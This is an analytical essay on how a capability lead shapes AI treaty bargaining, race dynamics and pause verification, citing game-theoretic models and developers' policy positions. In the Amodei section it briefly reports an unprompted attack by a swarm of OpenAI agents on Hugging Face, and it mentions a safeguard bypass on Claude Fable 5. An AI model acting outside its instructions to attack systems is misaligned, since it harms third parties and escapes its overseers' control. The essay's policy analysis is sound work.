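An interim freeze stops both sides from building while they negotiate. Hughes described the alternatives in 1921 as "either competition in production or stopping where we are". The side that is behind has to accept the leader's advantage during the talks, and the leader may then feel little pressure to finish them. Both sides also have a reason to rush to finish work before the freeze begins. Each side needs a way to check that the other has stopped, but they may not yet have agreed on inspections.

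Early talks leave less time to build. If each side can add only 0.02 a month, a rule with w = 0.8 would lead both to 0.2 after ten months. If the talks fix the shares after three months, each has built only 0.06, and together they build 0.28 less. In undated talking points on the nuclear treaty, the US government stressed both an early conclusion and the widest possible acceptance, but these aims can conflict because a few powers can settle terms quickly by leaving others out. In December 1921 the French ambassador asked for a place in the naval conversations because France feared that the others would settle a principle that counted against it, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921).

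The parties also know less early on. The 1985 Vienna Convention, which preceded the Montreal Protocol, committed its members to research on the ozone layer but set no binding limits on emissions.

### Seats and baselines in drafts for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a treaty to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. The draft makes the United States and China the first two members of an Executive Council, which decides by consensus, approves special inspections and appoints the head of the treaty's technical body. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions.

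Other states could join the council later. Scher and colleagues expect these may include states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development", and they leave the choice to negotiation. The draft names the United States and China as members, so they need not build anything more to win a seat, but other states have a reason to acquire something those two need.

The capability that brings a seat need not be an AI model. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the market for the memory that AI chips use. But even a very valuable capability may not bring a seat. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processor chips, yet because Taiwan's status is disputed, Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound without becoming a party, as it does with the Non-Proliferation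 Treaty.

The draft's main limit bans new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. This limit is the same for every member, so it does not reward earlier building. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up America's technological lead. Other parts of the draft would preserve some of what each party had built.

- Developers could keep using models from before the treaty, including those above the limit, though they could do only a limited amount of further training on them. A company that finished a very large model the day before the treaty took effect would own something that its rivals could not normally train afterwards.
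- Owners would keep their existing chips under monitoring. The council could limit new production to replacements and modest growth, so a country that entered with many more chips would probably stay ahead in running permitted models.
- Members could buy chip-making equipment only if the whole council agreed. Countries that already had factories would therefore have a lasting advantage.

An earlier cut-off for models would reduce the incentive to train one just before the treaty, but it would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using models that developers have already released openly. A ban on older models that companies have not released openly would be easier to enforce, but the leading developers would lose the most, and their governments might then refuse to sign.

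Finke's July 2026 paper looks at how such an agreement should end. Finke suggests that the signatories' incentives may depend heavily on the capability gap between the leading state and the next one when they sign, and assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. With a larger gap, Finke argues, the parties could lift the limits based on conditions that track the real risk more accurately, even if those conditions were harder to verify and had less precedent. This assumes that the leader cares most about reducing risk. A leader that cared more about staying ahead might use its position to keep the conditions vague. Finke reasons informally and does not estimate whether a larger lead would win the leader better terms.

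Finke recommends putting the limits in place first and working out later when to relax them. After five years, the parties would have to agree on conditions for relaxing the limits, extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This moves the question out of the first round of talks and into a later negotiation, which the parties can prepare for. Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the final years preparing for rapid development, and that the limits might have to cover this preparation too, which would make them harder to enforce.

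In Harstad's climate model, investment falls towards the end of an agreement because it will count against the investor in the next talks. New data centres could instead help their owner in those talks, since they would leave it stronger if the limits ended. Finke also proposes that a state leaving early because of extraordinary events give four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a large data centre. A state that already had the buildings and power supply would start with an advantage when the notice ran out.

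## What models of AI races say about a lead and an agreement

AI differs from battleships and missiles in two relevant ways. Building more capable systems may endanger everyone, including the builder, if people lose control of them. Advances also spread to rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Both features can, but don't always, reduce what North gains by building first.

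### Adding a shared risk and diffusion to the baseline

In the baseline, the treaty is worth 1 and failed talks leave D = 0.8, which the two sides divide according to their relative capability. Suppose failed talks would also start a race with a 50 percent chance that both sides lose everything. Failure then leaves 0.4 on average. If North raises its relative capability from 0.5 to 0.75, its share of the treaty rises by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, instead of the 0.2 it would gain without the risk. The extra capability costs 0.1, so North only breaks even.

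This assumes that the danger begins after the talks fail, but a powerful AI system could cause a disaster while North is still building it. Suppose that D is 0.8 again, and that North's extra building creates a 10 percent chance of losing everything before the talks open. North's expected share is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and it nets 0.48 after paying for its stock. That is more than the 0.45 it would net without the extra building, so North builds. South's net payoff falls from 0.45 to 0.22. North would accept a risk of up to about 14 percent, because it ignores what South would lose.

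The sides may also disagree about the danger. Suppose they are equally capable, but North thinks a race would be safe while South sees a 50 percent chance of disaster. Without a treaty, North expects to get 0.4 and South only 0.2. If each knows what the other believes, the Nash formula gives North 0.6 of the treaty's value. Raising its relative capability from 0.5 to 0.75 would bring North another 0.15. The less worried side gets better terms, so North has a reason to play down the danger whatever it believes.

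A shared fear of disaster can also make a deal possible. Suppose each side expects to get three quarters of whatever a race leaves. With D = 0.8, each expects 0.6 without a treaty, and a treaty worth 1 in total cannot give both that much. If both also see a 50 percent chance of disaster, each expects only 0.3 without a treaty, which leaves a surplus of 0.4 to divide. It is plausible that both sides would overestimate their share in this way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise.

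Diffusion has a simpler effect. If half of North's extra 0.10 in capability reaches South before the talks without South having to build it, the stocks are 0.15 and 0.10, and North's relative capability is 0.6. North gets 0.58 of the treaty and nets 0.43, less than if it had not built. With D = 0.8, North gains from building only if less than 40 percent of the addition spreads to South before the talks.

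### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first formal model of how an AI race could erode safety. In the model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. This AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams.

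If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead.

1. Suppose the leader chooses safety s and is ahead of the next team by Δ.
2. To overtake it, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an average payoff of about s − Δ.
3. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average.
4. The two are equal when s = Δ/e. The leader can therefore be this careful without tempting the follower to overtake.

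With maximum enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows safety of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With a lead of 0.8, the chance is 20 percent. This formalizes the argument that a lead lets a developer be more careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can make a race more dangerous. The table shows results from their formulas for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. A larger μ means skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

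| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams know nothing, because no team can tell that it needs to cut corners. Adding teams usually raises the risk. In the top row, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 percent when teams know nothing, and from 42 to 67 percent when they know everything.

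The team with the highest score always wins in this model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If a state's capability minus its safety is k, its chance of winning is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.2 in k wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and 98 percent of the time when m is 20.

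Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead is more likely to settle them. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close may cut safety drastically. Unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is larger, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. The warning about information in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore applies mainly to highly decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for something that works. It isn't clear which of these describes the path to much more powerful AI.

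These teams and states cannot choose their capability or negotiate, so the results describe only what happens without an agreement. But that outcome also affects the bargaining. Suppose North's lead raises its relative capability from 0.5 to 0.75 and also cuts the chance of disaster in a race from 50 to 25 percent. Failed talks then leave the two sides a combined 0.6 on average instead of 0.4. North's share of the treaty rises by 0.15 instead of 0.1, because a safer race makes North less dependent on a treaty.

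*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. In a related model, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the leader shares some discoveries in return for the laggard giving up another kind of technology. When pre-eminence brings large rewards, this exchange works only for some sizes of gap between them. A lead can therefore help an agreement by giving the leader advances it can choose to share.

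### When self-interest favours a pause

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly all economically important work) often argue that no state would stop while its rival might continue. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) shows when this argument fails.

In this model, two states, a front-runner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if the winner loses control of its system. W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 a state gets nothing when its rival wins safely. The winner loses control 15 percent of the time if it raced and never if it paused. A state improves its odds of winning by racing while its rival pauses.

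Roussel and colleagues derive how large C must be before each state prefers to pause. The table gives the results for W = 1 and fairly low technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1). The lead of 0.2 gives the front-runner an 88 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| A state prefers to pause when C is above | Equal capability | Front-runner leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Front-runner, if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | Any C |
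| Laggard, if the front-runner pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Front-runner, if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard, if the front-runner races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

When the states are equal and C is 3, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so. With a lead of 0.2 and the same C, the front-runner pauses but the laggard races, so the lead prevents a moratorium. When C is 5, the same lead helps, because the front-runner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then does best to pause too. This makes a mutual pause the only stable outcome, whereas equal states would still need to trust each other.

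The laggard is harder to stop because racing helps it more. If only the laggard raced, its chance of winning would rise from 12 to 38 percent, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. If only the front-runner raced, its chance of winning would rise just from 88 to 97 percent, with a catastrophe risk of almost 15 percent. A smaller winner's advantage (W) makes it easier for both to pause. At equal capability, cutting W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8.

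A "pause" in this model also lets both states keep competing to build superintelligence, but with complete safety, and the front-runner keeps the same odds as in a mutual race. A treaty that stopped both states from building it for decades would have different payoffs. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing expert letters, polls and new government institutes since 2023. This is reasonable evidence of growing concern, but it cannot show whether any government's C has passed a threshold.

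*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much bleaker result by assuming that the race has already begun. Suppose that deploying AI able to do all human cognitive work has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses 100. If there is no disaster, the first side to deploy gains 10 and the other gains nothing. The expected value of deploying first is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, while the expected value of letting the rival deploy first is −30. Both figures include the same expected loss of 30, so deploying first is better by 7 however bad the disaster would be. Tan calls the conditions under which states deploy despite expecting a net loss the "suicide region".

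The models differ on whether waiting makes anyone safer. In Tan's model, the rival will deploy anyway and is no more careful, so a state that waits still faces the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses reduces the chance of disaster, at least when it might have won. An agreement could therefore fail to restrain two states that see the danger clearly if neither believes the other will stop. Tan proposes sharing the prize or penalizing whoever deploys unsafely. In the example, if the first side had to give half its gain to the other, both would end up with −26.5 on average and neither would need to hurry.

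*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants' position in the race and their rivals' unsafe choices affected their behaviour, while their measured attitude to risk predicted it poorly. Participants took fewer unsafe steps when the risk to themselves was high. The effect of position fits the idea that laggards are harder to restrain, although a short game is weak evidence of how a government would decide.

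### How long a pause can last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two countries could keep a pause going if each might secretly break it. The November 2026 paper combines a leader's lead, diffusion and the cost of monitoring. Capability runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's capability, F_B, grows at the rate

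dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ(F − F_B).

The first term is the follower's own research, which speeds up as its research capacity grows (at rate γ) and as its models become better at research (φ). The second is diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap to the leader's capability, F, each month. Diffusion stops if the follower catches up.

In Gan's scenario the follower is six months behind, but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the gap is 6 units and the follower initially moves 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower covers about 4.1 units in the first six months and needs another six months for the remaining 1.9. In Gan's full model, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month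 and initially supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress.

A leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year and stay ahead. Gan calculates that if it spent that year on safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe would fall from 80 to 29 percent. But this assumes that the first country to reach the top level ends the danger from the other country's programme. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it also reaches that level, the chance falls only from 99 to 94 percent. Much of the case for using a lead for safety research depends on which assumption is right.

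A longer pause needs both countries to stop. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that breaks the agreement later can advance faster. A follower that secretly restarted on the first day would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.61 months if it restarted after a year of compliance and 5.74 months after two years. The leader therefore has less time to respond to a secret restart as the pause goes on, even though its visible lead stays the same.

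Gan then works out how much monitoring the countries need and whether they would pay for it.

1. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks the agreement without the other responding in time. If the other finds out in time and restarts, both get 1.0.
2. Breaking the agreement doesn't pay if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.
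3. Discoveries arrive at random, at a rate of m a month. With a 12-month response window, a 32 percent chance requires m = 0.0319. A window half as long would require twice the rate.
4. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Complying is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27 = 0.0556.
5. At that rate, the response window must be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this level in month 18.9, after which the countries would no longer find the monitoring worth its cost.

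Better terms can extend this limit.

| Terms | Shortest workable catch-up time | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 months | 14.8 |
| Matched safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never |

The pause in these examples is due to end after 36 months. The calculation applies only until month 31.8, because a later breach would not succeed before the scheduled restart. Even when the conditions hold, mutual racing is also a stable outcome.

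*Matched safety research* means the follower does as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check this along with the pause. Gan assumes that the follower matches the leader only while both countries comply, so the commitment makes cooperation safer without making a breach more attractive. In the example, the commitment cuts the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and is willing to pay more for monitoring. The follower's catch-up time doesn't change, but a shorter response window is enough to sustain the agreement.

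### Why near-equals are harder to police

A follower with as much computing power as the leader relies on its own research, which doesn't run out as the gap closes. Starting six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which costs more than either country would pay in the basic example. They could start an agreement if monitoring cost half as much, but at the full cost they could do so only if the follower were at least 11.6 months behind.

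If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. An agreement then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. In Gan's example, the countries cannot sustain a pause if six months of full-speed progress is enough, but they can sustain one until month 12.4 if a decisive lead requires 12 months of such progress.

Building a lead before the talks can lengthen the response window, but it can also make the other side less willing to comply, because a stronger leader may expect more from a race. Gan's basic example gives each country half the control over the outcome if both race. If the leader would get 55 percent instead, the follower gains less from cooperation and has more reason to cheat, so the last month in which an agreement is workable falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60 percent, it falls to 2.9.

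Gan stresses that the inputs are illustrative. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the share of progress that comes from diffusion. Gan also chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost. The results are sensitive to these inputs. When Gan uses the scenario's much higher risk of catastrophe in a race, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even if it catches the follower cheating. The pause can hold only between month 6.1, when the leader's threat to restart becomes credible, and month 10.4.

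The example also treats being overtaken, even temporarily, as decisive. Yet in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader but still loses the race to the top level once the leader restarts. Monitoring costs include equipment and staff but not the risk that inspectors expose secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever the countries expect, so Gan does not solve for how much each would invest before an agreement, which is the decision North faces.

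Two papers consider how rivals might slow down without a treaty. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms would stop if their rivals did, but when they cannot monitor each other well, each may wait for the others to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a slower pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide how capable their internal systems are.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other through threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from destabilising AI projects because rivals could sabotage the projects. The paper compares this to nuclear deterrence and says it may soon exist between major powers. It suggests ways to stabilise the situation but does not call for attacks.

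Effective threats of this kind would make a lead less valuable in talks. Suppose D is 0.8 and, if the talks failed, South could push North's project back to equality four times out of five. North's extra capability would then raise its expected position only from 0.5 to 0.55. North would gain 0.04 of the treaty by building but lose 0.10, so it would do better not to build.

But sabotage might not work. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. They cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's commentary *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. If South cannot carry out its threat, or North doesn't believe it will, North has as much reason to build as before.

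Threats that are too credible could also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence may also be temporary, because new technology can change what each side can do. If South expects North's project to become harder to disrupt, South has a reason to take preventive action.

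### What no model yet combines

The table shows which parts of the problem the main models include.

| Model | Parties choose how much to build | Building can cause a shared disaster | Advances spread | Hidden capability | Bargaining over shares | Secret breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel and Skaperdas | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Meirowitz and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
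| Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Gan | No | Yes | Yes | Only after a breach | No | Yes |

The models of arming explain how much the sides build when they expect to bargain, but they leave out the danger from the technology itself. The AI models include that danger, but they take each side's capability as given, and none has the sides bargain over how to divide the gains. Adding the results together would miss how building, danger and bargaining affect each other.

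North might build data centres before the talks to lengthen its lead. South might build them too if it expects a pause to freeze AI capability but not computing power. In Gan's example, if South had as much computing power as North, it could catch up so quickly that no pause would be worth its monitoring cost, even with South still six months behind at signing. Whether South would build that much depends on what it expects from a race, how much it can copy and what terms North would offer.

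## AI developers' case for leading first

AI developers and their allies have argued publicly for building first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies the argument to the United States and China in its policy paper *2028* (2026). It wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028, and calls a lead "a fundamental prerequisite" for democracies to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. It also thinks talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage in capability.

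Part of the reasoning concerns safety. Anthropic expects that if Chinese companies are level or close behind, developers in both countries will release models sooner and test them less, and governments will put off regulation for fear of falling behind. This could be true even if the two countries never negotiated, and it matches the race models in which a leader can be more careful.

Anthropic expects the countries that build the most capable systems to shape the rules for everyone. It also expects a large US lead to attract allies and give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. It doesn't say what Beijing would concede or get in return.

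Anthropic would create the lead partly by holding China back. In May it estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It said the gap was small because of smuggled chips, data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad, and *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Closing these routes would lower China's disagreement payoff as well as raise America's.

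Others had made similar arguments. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that every month of lead will matter for safety because a tight race would force both sides to drop their precautions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that he worried about an evenly matched race between the United States and China. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the think tank Institute for Progress, also want a longer American lead, partly to "increase US leverage in international negotiations".

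### A seat at the table

A related argument is that an AI company that cares about safety needs models among the most capable in existence, or nobody will consult it. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal effectively with AI's effects on society, and that advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough.

Amodei makes Anthropic's case for leading in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy a careful developer's practices. His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but also works somewhat for others.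 He also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Amodei's account supports staying near the frontier more clearly than it supports leading. A company a few months behind could still recruit good researchers and publish its safety methods. It is hard to tell what being a few months ahead adds, and Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring.

### Slowing down without giving up the lead

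By September 2026 Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of new AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
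2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei uses the SALT talks as his model for a limit on how fast AI may improve itself.

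Amodei calls this "pacing" and stresses that it doesn't mean stopping. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that companies could gain this time by acting together, without losing their commercial advantage or America's lead. But he also accepts, as Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down*, that the size of the lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down. American companies can then use the months of their lead to work on safety, and a larger lead allows more caution.

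ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates how quickly a slowdown would use up the American lead. By public release dates, Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

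If this is right, Chinese companies depend heavily on new American models to learn from. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the real gap might hardly change. Cutting computing power would narrow the gap more. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same, halving America's computing power would remove a little over three of the 13 months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down by itself and stay ahead. Gan's model of a pause relies on the same idea.

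Advocates of speed see less room for delay. In 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, says the US lead over China is six to nine months and "every month counts". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* replies that the safety rules under discussion would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent.

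The estimates of distillation rest on little evidence, but they also count against building first. In the earlier baseline, building before talks was no longer worthwhile once 40 percent of the new capability spread to the other side. Among AI developers, about half of the lead seems to spread, though a lead measured in months is not quite the same as the baseline's stock. Developers can reduce this spread by keeping models to themselves, but a model that outsiders can't use earns little money and is harder for others to see.

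### Bargaining with other developers

A lead raises a developer's disagreement payoff, because the company with the best model tends to do well without an agreement to slow down. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lead may therefore disappear before long negotiations end.

Rivals have responded to the offers that were easier for Anthropic to make. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon endorsed the September essay, and that OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too.

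There is less evidence that other developers respond when one takes a step that sets back its own work. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first stage of building it, from November to January, a six-week delay he called "very substantial". Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, but it must have prepared them well before Anthropic's announcement and could be delaying other work without saying so publicly, so the releases don't prove that it refused to follow.

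Developers have also made promises about when they would hold back. The table sets these beside what they have done.

| Date | Company | Promise or action | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI | Promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project close to building human-level AI, and to help it | To be settled case by case |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Set safety requirements for its models | It might relax them if a rival released a high-risk system without them |
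| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate | It would not pause without a significant lead |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused its largest training run for a few weeks | OpenAI decided when to resume |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Anthropic will decide in January whether to wait longer |

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes OpenAI's 2025 clause and its pause. Semafor reported Anthropic's February change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

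The February policy fits Anthropic's wider argument, since its premise is that a lead makes it practical for a company to pause. But if two equally advanced companies both follow this policy, neither will pause. Each company also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, so its rivals can't rely on its promise to pause.

OpenAI paused to tighten its security and run more tests. Anthropic paused to protect its new model from theft and improve the model's behaviour, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). Neither pause was part of a trade and, as in the river example, a rival has no reason to offer anything in return for a pause that will happen anyway. Anthropic's delay could still reassure rivals, because the company gave something up by waiting. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes such measures as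 experiments rather than permanent commitments. He wants a law, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

Critics doubt that a company can put safety first when it answers to investors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about. He adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead with the sale in November.

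Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The company has an independent trust that is meant to hold it to that mission. Before the sale, it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Its shares rose 5 percent on the day it announced the delay, which is weak evidence that investors did not punish it for waiting.

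Rivals would also need to know whether a company had slowed down. Embedded evaluators could help, and Anthropic has begun working with them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic from inside and found that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, describes how Anthropic removed so much from the public report that some outside researchers questioned the study's rigour. States face the same problem with weapons inspections.

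Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a reason to keep its client happy. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert doubts that anyone can measure the frontier.

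### Bargaining with a government

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* calls the most powerful model in the world at the time. It went live on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday. The Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreigners' access to the model, apparently including those living in the United States. Officials seem to have acted because of a way to get round the model's safeguards and a phone call from the head of Amazon. Anthropic later released newer versions, including Fable 5.2 in November.

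A better model may weaken a developer's bargaining position against its own government if it makes the government more likely to block the model. Suppose that, without an agreement on rules, a model would earn 100 a year if allowed and has a 10 percent chance of being blocked. The developer's disagreement payoff is then 90. A more capable model would earn 150 if allowed, but if it frightened officials enough to raise the chance of a block to 50 percent, the disagreement payoff would fall to 75.

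Blocking a model can hurt the government too. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and an administration that believes this won't want to stop a leading American company for long. But the company's American rivals have the same leverage. If they are only a few months behind, the government can do without any one company for a while.

Anthropic has asked for more government power over its models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei proposes compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with the government able to block models that fail. In November he also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Such laws would limit what Anthropic could do without the government's consent, but they would also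 bind its rivals, who could no longer take customers from a company that chose to wait.

That is also why critics suspect a cartel. The American Conservative argues that established companies can afford heavy regulation while new ones cannot. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Amodei would regulate only frontier companies, but Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a start-up that makes AI videos, thinks this would still let the incumbents write the rules and keep competitors out. Exempting smaller companies answers only part of the objection, because they would face the same burden once they caught up.

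Anthropic's position at the frontier has not yet won it the law it wants. Within three days of the September essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". Amodei's November proposals came after the Democrats won control of the next Congress, which takes office in January 2027. If Congress adopts the proposals, the election may be a bigger reason than Anthropic's lead.

### Bargaining between states

A lead is most likely to raise the leader's disagreement payoff (what it gets if there is no agreement) when the bargaining is between states, because no higher authority can order the leader to stop. The gain is smaller if a race could end in disaster for both sides, as in the earlier models. The gain also depends on whether the leader can offer the other side anything.

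Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Suppose that without an agreement, the United States would get 0.5, and China would get 0.3 if it had American chips or 0.2 if it didn't. An agreement is worth 1 in total if it lets China buy the chips and 0.9 if it doesn't. The table shows the terms when the two countries split the gains from an agreement equally.

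| Export controls apply | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Only if the talks fail | 0.65 | 0.35 |
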